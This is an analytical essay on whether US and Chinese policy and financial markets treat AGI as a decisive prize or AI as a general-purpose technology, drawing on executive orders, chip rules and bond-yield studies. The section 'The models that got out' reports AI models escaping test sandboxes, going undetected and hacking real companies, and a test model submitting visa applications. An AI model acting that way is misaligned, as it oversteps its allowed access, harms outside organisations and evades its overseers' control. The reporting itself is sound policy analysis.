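In July 2025, a month after members of Congress told a hearing that America had to win the race to superintelligence, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. *Winning the Race* opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These are the benefits of a market leader, which has to keep earning them.

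Most of the plan fits that reading. It sets no goal of building AGI. According to the plan, slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, is holding AI back. It proposes training for workers, support for open models, places where firms can test products under lighter rules, and faster permits for data centres. Much of this matches Jeffrey Ding's view that the widest adopter of a general-purpose technology gains the most from it. Other passages, on enforcing chip controls and testing frontier models for security risks, suit either belief. A year later, in a list of the administration's AI policies, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summed up the plan as a call to remove regulations that hold America back.

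### Victory as market share

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (text on Ballotpedia), an order to help American firms sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, measures victory by market share. He says America will have won if most of the world runs on American chips and models in five years, and lost if it runs on Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. Market share is a sensible measure for a contest that goes on indefinitely, but an odd one for somebody who expects the first company to build superintelligence to end the contest.

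Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, also attacked the decisive-prize view. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a smaller leap than many people had expected, Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. Sacks said the pessimists had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the best models were in fact close in ability. He was denying two beliefs in the decisive-prize view, that automated AI research will sharply accelerate progress and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. The first denial now looks weak, since AI speeds up research at the leading companies. The second has held up better, at least among American companies.

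These statements could be salesmanship, and Sacks comes from the technology industry. Decisions that involve giving something up are better evidence. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier rules. An official who thought a lead of a few months could settle the balance of power would be unlikely to sell part of that lead for a quarter of the revenue. Defenders of the sale argued that Chinese firms would stay dependent on American chips and have less reason to support Huawei, which makes sense if the competition lasts for decades.

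Some of Trump's language suggests the other belief. In a November 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, he described a race for global technology dominance and compared the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission itself aims to use AI in government-funded science, in fields such as energy, materials and medicine. A month later, in an order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that leadership in AI would bring "dominance across many domains". That phrase could easily have come from someone who sees AI as a widely useful technology.

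The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, also buys AI as a general-purpose tool. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Buying from eight competing suppliers makes sense for a tool the military wants to use widely, whereas a government trying to control one decisive system would more likely have chosen a single supplier and excluded the others.

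### Mythos and the June order

Safety had little place in this policy at first. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that made AI companies disclose their internal safety tests. A month later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". But on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up government testing of the most advanced models before release.

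Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* credits the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strikingly good at finding security holes in software. Opponents of regulation had argued that models would never become powerful enough to threaten national security, and Mythos made that hard to defend. They had a sympathetic president and direct access to him, but the model's abilities mattered more. Transformer has long favoured regulation, so it has an interest in calling the outcome inevitable. Still, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also links the order to the security holes that models like Mythos had exposed.

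The order is deliberately weak. Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's advantage. The version he signed does not compel companies to share anything. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credits American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that the opponents of regulation are still in charge. It points out that the Treasury leads the order's new cybersecurity clearing house, while the agencies with most of the government's expertise are only consulted. Transformer and CSIS disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Transformer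 is explaining why the government acted at all and CSIS is judging how far it went.

Under the order, a company that develops a new frontier model can give it to the government for testing. If the model passes a classified threshold for hacking ability, the government gets sole access for up to 30 days, apparently so that it can repair important systems before attackers have similar tools. The government wants a lead of a few weeks, but its plan differs from the decisive-prize view because officials expect the lead to disappear and want to use it to make the country safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists equally practical tasks for the agencies, which are to set up a central exchange for information on weaknesses that AI finds, better protect national security systems, and modernise government networks.

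Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had long dismissed such risks, responded to the order by asking Congress to address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China", according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on LessWrong. He had changed his mind about the danger but still saw China as a rival.

### The models that got out

During the summer, AI models broke into real organisations while companies were testing them. In August, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access. It reportedly used an unknown security flaw to escape its test environment, went undetected for days and attacked another company. They also list three cases in which Anthropic's models left a test environment and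 hacked somebody else, and Anthropic did not notice for months.

By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

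The incidents count against one belief in the decisive-prize view, that the builder will keep control. The House Democrats responded by asking for testimony under oath, independent experts and regulation. They worried that hospitals or banks could be next, and they also wrote about mass unemployment. They did not mention China or which country would build a more powerful system first.

People could be alarmed by any of this without accepting a theory about superintelligence. But people who worry about AI risk did play a part. Anthropic, whose founders have warned about AI for years, built Mythos. The Democrats knew about the break-ins because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced them. Otherwise officials would probably have learned of them later, from the victims or from journalists. The companies were reporting events, though, not arguing that AGI would give its owner lasting power.

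### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the resulting one-page accord, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators. Amodei signed it but called it only a start.

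This is hard to reconcile with a belief in a decisive prize. A company that could gain enough power to dominate the world could presumably dominate the American government too, so a president who expected that would want much more than a promise. Trump instead treated the companies as an important industry with a safety problem.

The same day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). TechSpot quotes the order's explanation that AI systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump had previously complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In official American usage, "Super Intelligence" therefore now covers everything that agencies used to call AI, including chatbots on government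 websites. Counts of references to superintelligence in American documents after that date will mostly reflect how well agencies follow the order.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose name comes from the same rebranding. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff and are supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

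ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump giving the Force the job of making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He added that many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Both are standard examples of technologies whose benefits came as they spread. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes the Force's purpose as keeping the United States ahead in the AI race and protecting Americans' interests.

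The Force's work so far has been almost entirely about protection. On 15 October it held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to evaluate three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks, breaches and other failures.

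According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but they discussed no new laws or rules. The 120-day window closes in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to call the Force a failure, but nothing in its agenda resembles a project to build AGI first. Putting an intelligence chief in charge might suggest secrecy or sabotage, but it is also a natural choice when the immediate problem is hacking.

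Trump's opinion of AI's dangers changed several times that autumn, but he consistently wanted to stay ahead of China. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he hosted a ceremony for the safety accord. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg. He did not say in any of these remarks that a lead would become permanent, or that some system would end the competition.

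### Chips by remote access

A fairly strict American rule on AI chips took effect on the day Trump spoke against regulation. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in November 2026. Earlier controls dealt mainly with shipping chips to China, so Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in other countries.

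The rule fits poorly with Sacks's definition of victory. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is an export customer, and it depends on American technology that Washington can withdraw at short notice. Cutting the company off gives up that income and leverage. The rule makes more sense for a government that wants to slow China's most advanced models now, even if Chinese firms turn to Huawei sooner as a result. Someone who believed in a decisive prize would readily accept that trade-off.

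An ordinary security official might also support restricting China's remote access to American computing power, because Chinese models can help with hacking and military planning without coming anywhere near AGI. Protecting American AI companies from cheap Chinese competitors is a third motive. The rule fits both beliefs, so the best way to tell which one Washington is acting on is to look at its other policies. A government guarding a decisive lead would restrict both remote access and chip sales. If Washington restricted remote access but still let Nvidia sell H200s to China, it would look like a government bargaining among several interests.

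### What Beijing asks for

The Chinese leadership's best-known statement on general AI dates from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, told officials to take the development of 通用人工智能 seriously, foster innovation and guard against risks. The term can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. The city of Beijing showed how officials understood the term a month later, when it published measures to promote 通用人工智能. The measures covered computing power and training data for large models, and uses in government services, medicine, finance and city management.

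Lu Chuanying, who studies technology governance at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a government-linked think tank, goes further. In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026), he states that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also contains a cautious phrase about 通用人工智能, so his claim looks wrong if that term means AGI and right if it means versatile models. Lu may have overlooked the phrase, but he is well placed to know how officials use the term, so his claim is some evidence for the modest reading.

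The AI+ Initiative much more clearly treats AI as a general-purpose technology. The State Council published it in August 2025 as a programme for putting AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government, and it does not mention AGI. Its main targets are for adoption of new AI devices and software agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government would be unlikely to measure success by adoption if it thought that nearly all the value would go to whoever built one system first.

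Lu describes China's approach as a "general-purpose infrastructure path". In his account, the state connects data centres into networks, opens up settings where AI can be used and coordinates ministries, so that abilities accumulate across the economy, rather than betting on one technical route. A race to AGI would call for pooling chips for one enormous training run. China's chips are scattered among competing companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and among data centres sponsored by local governments, and there is no public evidence that Beijing is pooling them.

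Beijing has even turned chips away. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Chinese officials said they worried about security flaws in Nvidia's products, and the order may have been a bargaining move in trade talks. It also protected Huawei. Whatever the motives, a leadership that expected decisive AGI within a few years would have taken every chip it could get. Giving up computing power now to build a domestic industry for the 2030s is a bet that AI will keep bringing benefits for a long time.

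### The companies that do want AGI

China's leading laboratories are more ambitious about AGI than its government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said in interviews that his company's goal is AGI. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, has described its mission the same way. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the main aim of the company's AI work, and that September he named superintelligence as the eventual goal.

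These statements show that some of the people building Chinese AI think AGI is feasible and perhaps near, but not that anyone expects it to bring world domination. Wu was explaining a capital spending plan of 380 billion yuan, which he justified by the share of the world's economic activity that AGI might take over. Altman was also talking about AGI in 2017, while Washington mostly ignored him, so a laboratory's ambitions are a poor guide to its government's beliefs. Those ambitions matter more if the government comes to rely on the laboratories for advice.

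Beijing shows some signs of taking them more seriously than before. Xi Jinping met Liang, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and other technology executives in February 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported soon afterwards that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. The advice could reflect the secrecy expected of a government that believes in a decisive prize. It could also come from an older fear of detention, since Canada detained a Huawei executive in 2018 at Washington's request. Secrecy has not extended to the models themselves, because Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best ones for anyone to download.

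CNAS considered four interpretations of China's intentions and found that the truth was probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. It concluded that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. This seems about right on the public evidence, though China's position is still shifting towards AGI.

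### Is Beijing racing, or will it soon?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is the fullest argument that China's part in the race for AGI dominance is imaginary. He accepts that the two countries compete over chips, markets and weapons, but he sees no good evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He thinks belief in such a race could create one. American officials who expect China to race will race themselves, restrict chips and treat safety talks as a trap. Chinese officials will then see a rival openly seeking dominance through AI, and may reasonably decide that they need a crash programme of their own.

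Lu writes that the United States began laying the groundwork for AGI systematically in 2016, and cites the Obama administration's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, but that report gave general AI almost no weight in its policy advice. Lu also cites Trump's Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, and concludes that AGI is the ultimate goal of the American approach. American commissioners made the same kind of mistake when they read a race to AGI into Chinese industrial plans. Lu wrote in June 2026, before Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence." A Chinese analyst who now reads that the United States has a Super Intelligence Force, under its intelligence chief, to keep it ahead of the world in "Super Intelligence" could understandably make the same mistake.

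The American think tank CNAS has a moderate reading of China, but it recommends an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also wants Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. The first proposal is the clearest sign of the decisive-prize view in any of these documents. The second assumes that the first country to build AGI could still lose its lead. These are contingency plans from a private organisation, but they might still worry readers in Beijing.

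On the opposing side, the claim that Beijing will start racing once AGI looks close is easier to defend than the claim that it is already racing in secret. Despite years of reports from spies and physicists, the Soviet Union had only a small atomic programme until August 1945. Two weeks after the United States demonstrated the bomb at Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee with nearly unlimited resources, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. If an AI system gave the United States an obvious military advantage, China's adoption targets would be a poor guide to what it did next.

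Lu's article also gives this side some support. He wants governments to treat AGI as a strategic matter, because markets alone cannot sustain such long and uncertain research, and he thinks it could reshape the distribution of power between countries. But he comes nowhere near calling for a crash programme. He also insists that there is no single road to AGI and no ranking between the two countries' approaches, which would be hard to accept for someone who expected one winner. Still, a Chinese policy specialist who writes this way in 2026 is closer to this side than Pan Yunhe was in 2016, when he dismissed general AI as remote.

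A shortage of advanced chips limits what China could achieve with a late start. The Soviet Union could mine its own uranium once it had found enough, but China still can't match Nvidia's chips in quantity or quality. The shortage makes a sudden Chinese sprint less likely to succeed, though it doesn't make Beijing less likely to try. It also gives Washington and Beijing a reason to talk while China is behind. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

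If China began a crash programme next year, that would not settle the argument between Ó hÉigeartaigh and his critics. He could say that American talk of dominance had provoked it, while his critics could reply that they had predicted it. Deciding between them would require knowing the reasons Chinese leaders gave one another, and the records of those discussions would probably stay closed for decades.

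## Are investors betting on a useful technology or on AGI?

American technology companies spend far more on AI than either government does. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres for AI. The five companies spent 155 billion dollars in 2022 and 381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026, mostly the companies' own, is about 755 billion, or 2.4 per cent of American GDP. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the boom of the late 1990s.

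Those sums alone don't show what the companies expect. A company needs chips, electricity and data centres whether it expects AI to answer customers and write software or expects AGI in 2028. Strong demand for a useful technology raises the value of all three.

Wachter and Wachter worked backwards from the spending to the belief that would justify it. If companies expect at least to break even on their last dollar of investment, the projected 2027 spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. In their model, this adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, which is large but fits the general-purpose view. The calculation can't be used to identify companies that overspend because they are afraid of falling behind.

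Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that faster growth would raise future profits but would also raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would lower share prices too. People may also buy AI shares as insurance. In Chen (2026), *Hedging the Singularity*, the typical investor fears a sudden jump in AI that makes the economy much richer but cuts their own consumption by a quarter. AI shares would do well in that event, so investors pay extra for them. If the chance of such a jump is 1 per cent each year, AI shares in the model trade at about twice the price of other shares, relative to dividends. Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline, and he says one of its propositions, on a different point, is wrong, so the doubling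 is best taken as an illustration.

### The interest-rate test

Government bonds avoid some of these problems, because they pay the same amount whichever company does well. Their prices depend partly on how much people want to save. If people became sure that they would soon be much richer, they would want to spend some of that money now, so they would borrow more and save less. Lenders could then charge more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Economists write the relation as the Ramsey rule:

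r = ρ + θg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer having something now to having it later.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption.
- θ (theta) is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, somebody who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar.

Suppose ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1. Growth of 3 per cent a year then gives an interest rate of 4 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent. Someone who will be 30 per cent richer next year will value a dollar less then than now, so they will lend one only if they get about $1.30 back, plus a cent for impatience. Economists' estimates of θ run from roughly 0.5 to 5, and even at 0.5, growth of 30 per cent would give a rate of 16 per cent.

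If people believe there is a risk of extinction, the rate rises through ρ, because they save less for years they may not live to see. If people thought there was a 2 per cent chance each year that everyone would die, ρ would rise from 1 to about 3 per cent, and the rate with 3 per cent growth would rise from 4 to about 6. There is no direct evidence on how bond markets react to extinction risk, but individuals do seem to save more when they expect to live longer. In an earlier EA Forum post, Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives and they responded by saving more and spending more on education.

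High interest rates would show that investors expected very fast growth or feared extinction, but not that they believed in a decisive prize, since they could expect every country to share in the growth. Low rates are better evidence about that belief, because an investor who expects the economy to grow at 2 per cent a year for the next thirty years would find it hard to believe that AI will soon speed up its own improvement and give its owner overwhelming power.

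### How far rates would have to rise

The table shows how much each of several beliefs would add to the 30-year real interest rate, according to the EA Forum post. Chow and colleagues assumed that the economy grows at 1.8 per cent a year until transformative AI arrives, and that there is then an 85 per cent chance that growth jumps to 30 per cent and a 15 per cent chance that humanity dies out.

| What investors expect | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
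| --- | --- |
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual American rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, below the 2.8 per cent the model gives with no prospect of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors firmly rejected the idea of transformative AI within ten years and probably did not think it likely within thirty.

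The first row of the table shows a weakness in the test. If investors gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2043, the rate would rise by only half a point, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide. The test can rule out a widespread, confident belief that AGI is close, but not a widespread belief that there is a small chance that it is.

Rates have since gone up. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the American neutral rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. That is close to what the table gives for a 20 per cent chance by 2043. But AI news doesn't seem to be the cause. Four estimates of the neutral rate each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major model releases.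 News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise and central bank meetings for none of it, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

The method could miss an effect of AI that built up gradually between releases. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that long-term bond investors may be adjusting to AI companies' spending plans. Kirchner, in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, also thinks investment in AI has pushed up long-term yields. Even if they are right, the rise in yields isn't good evidence that investors believe in AGI, because a boom in ordinary data centres would also increase demand for loans.

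### Yields that fell when models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked more closely at model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields, the returns that investors get from buying bonds at the current price, fell around these dates. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds, and it lasted about six weeks. The 2025 version, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, found the same pattern.

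Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4 per cent of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. For 30 days on either side the figure is 13 per cent, so the evidence is fairly good for the shorter period but weak for the longer one.

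On Metaculus, a forecasting website where people predict when general AI will arrive, the predicted date moved closer after 17 of the releases and further away after 13. The fall in yields came mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved closer.

This is the opposite of what the simple rule predicts, since yields should have risen if investors had taken good news about AI to mean faster growth. In a standard model, the fall in yields implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be a strange reaction to faster progress in AI.

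Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. If the gains from AI go mostly to people who already own a lot of risky assets, those who buy safe bonds may expect to be worse off and save more. Rich people may also save most of what they gain from AI. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron discuss the possibility that AI will improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. PIMCO, a large bond investor, thinks AI could lower real rates for some years through extra saving and better public finances, even if it raises growth in the long run. All these explanations are compatible with the view that AI is a general-purpose technology.

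Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Investors may expect broader growth from AI that spreads than from AI that a few companies control. The difference is not yet well established, however. There have been few major open releases, and Andrews and Farboodi got results similar to their original ones when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, though that average could hide an opposite reaction to a handful of releases.

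Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because the releases moved the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. That seems right, but a move of a tenth of a percentage point is tiny compared with the 13 points in the table.

### Could believers be there without moving the rate?

People often confuse two objections to the test. The first is that few traders believe AGI is near. This is a serious problem for using bond yields to forecast AGI, since those few could be right. But if the question is what investors believe, the objection answers it, because it means most of them don't expect AGI soon.

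The other objection is that some investors do believe AGI is close but can't move prices much. Private investors held about 17 trillion dollars of American government debt when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was close, runs a fund that reportedly manages more than 1.5 billion dollars, less than 0.01 per cent of that. Believers also have reasons not to bet against government bonds. Yields might fall for years before they rose, and the investor could run out of money first. The bet might pay off when everybody was already rich, or never, if AI killed everyone first. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, has said publicly that he made such a bet, but most believers have easier ways to make money.

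Chow and colleagues put more trust in markets. They estimate that a rise of 3 percentage points in long-term rates would earn people who had bet on it about 1 trillion dollars, which should attract plenty of capital. They also note that in 1954, after the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461 per cent, although the government had not revealed that the bomb used lithium. But those investors had a narrow question to answer and could expect to profit soon, whereas a bet on AGI might take decades to settle.

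The rule itself may also fail when the future is very uncertain. Careful people save more when they can't tell whether they will be rich or poor. In the simplest version, with v for the variance of growth, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²v

If θ is 2 and ρ is 1 per cent, certain growth of 7 per cent gives a real rate of 15 per cent. If growth has the same average but a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, v is 0.04 and the rate is only 7 per cent. Wachter and Wachter use a more elaborate model, in which further jumps in AI productivity are uncertain. Expected long-run growth in their model is about 7 per cent a year, yet the real rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

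New products also complicate the link between expected growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make extra money less valuable, but new goods might not. Someone who expected AI to produce a treatment for ageing in twenty years would have a very good reason to save for it.

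Given these objections, low interest rates are weaker evidence against belief in AGI than they looked in 2023. But low rates still make it unlikely that most investors confidently expect AGI within a few years, unless those investors also expect it to make their own incomes extremely risky.

### A pitch deck and a fund

A few investors and founders have said directly that whoever gets ahead first will stay ahead. In a 2023 fundraising presentation, obtained by TechCrunch and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic pitched investors on the prediction that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

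The claim is milder than the decisive-prize view in some ways, because it concerns several companies gaining a lead over competitors rather than one gaining power over other countries. It also shows what Anthropic thought would persuade investors, not necessarily what did. Amazon and Google had ordinary business reasons to invest, since they are Anthropic's largest commercial partners as well as its largest shareholders, according to PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies. Google also makes a rival model, Gemini. Owning part of a competitor makes as much sense if several companies will do well as it does if one will win and nobody knows which.

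The prediction was about the period after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it is too early to say it failed. There is little sign of it coming true yet, since OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness LP, invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer. Anyone who expected AI to be useful and popular would buy the same things. They let him profit without guessing which laboratory will reach AGI, and he could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on a stock exchange because both were private. He has written that he believes in a decisive prize, but his investments alone would not show it. His clients may believe it too, or they may just think he is good at choosing shares.

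*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that vagueness helps to raise money, because investors with different hopes for a technology can all fund it when nobody has settled what it will do. The pitch deck fits this argument well. The paper's broader argument, that promises and financial speculation sustain each other, explains less about AI companies now that they have so many paying customers.

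### What the customers pay

Anthropic's ordinary business has become large. In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, the company reported third-quarter revenue of 17 billion dollars, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune covered the figures that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Some of Anthropic's sales involve companies that own its shares, so the revenue isn't entirely independent of investors' enthusiasm. Still, customers were paying for what the models could do at the time, and they would get no share of any future prize.

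The same filing disclosed about 895 billion dollars in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Continued growth could cover the commitments, although they look like a bet on something much bigger than selling software. Revenue grew by about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. If it grew by only 10 per cent a quarter for the next five years, it would total about 1.07 trillion dollars over that period. That would leave little for salaries or profit, and very few companies have grown so fast from such a size. The commitments therefore show that Anthropic is extremely confident about demand, but not whether it expects to win a decisive prize.

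The price investors have paid for Anthropic suggests that they give little weight to AGI. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* put the company's value at 965 billion dollars in June 2026, when its annualized revenue was more than 50 billion. That is about 19 times revenue for a company whose revenue was growing about twelvefold a year.

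Suppose investors saw a 1 per cent chance that Anthropic would one day make profits equal to a tenth of the world's annual output of more than 100 trillion dollars. At 20 times profits, that chance would be worth about 2 trillion dollars. Discounted at 8 per cent a year over ten years, it would still be worth over 900 billion, almost the whole value of the company. The existing business must be worth a good deal, so investors either think the chance is well below 1 per cent or doubt that a government would let shareholders keep the money.

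### How far the argument about governments applies

Governments recognized that AI was useful without much help from people who warned about AGI. The same is true of investors today, and the evidence is stronger because anyone can check whether AI is producing revenue, which is a reason to invest. Few people now buying shares in chipmakers need to appeal to superintelligence to explain their purchases.

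The worry that warnings do harm by spreading belief in a decisive prize applies less to investors than to governments. A government that adopts this belief may turn to secrecy, sabotage or a crash programme, which it would otherwise have little reason to choose. An investor who adopts it mostly buys the same chips, power and shares as other investors, perhaps sooner and in larger amounts.

The early years of the AI companies are the main exception. A laboratory that must spend heavily for years before it has much to sell needs backers who believe in something customers can't yet buy. A few believers could then decide whether the company existed. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in those years, and Anthropic was still at an early stage when it told investors that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch.

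## How can a warning about AGI encourage a race?

Some of the people who warned governments about AGI wanted everyone to slow down, but a government that comes to see AGI as a decisive prize may try to win it instead. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an early 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explained how such a warning can backfire. As a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, he had often seen how people react to these ideas.

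### A warning in two parts

Karnofsky imagines someone trying to get a friend to care about AI risk. The argument is that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The speaker starts with AI's power because the friend won't care about haste without believing that AI will be powerful. But that point is also easier to understand, so the friend accepts it before taking in the danger and says that the right people or countries had better build AI first.

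In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has chosen the competition frame over the caution frame. People in the competition frame ask who will build powerful AI first, because whoever does could make crucial decisions for everyone else. They may want more investment in AI in democracies, or want to speed up a company whose leaders they trust. People in the caution frame ask whether everyone could lose by rushing, either because AI develops dangerous goals or because people racing for power lock in their own values. They want more trust between the major powers and less money for AI research. Karnofsky sees merit in both frames but expects people to overrate competition.

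He worries most about national security officials. He thinks governments are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and care much less about global dangers such as pandemics. An official with those priorities who hears that AI is dangerous may conclude that his own country has to build it first.

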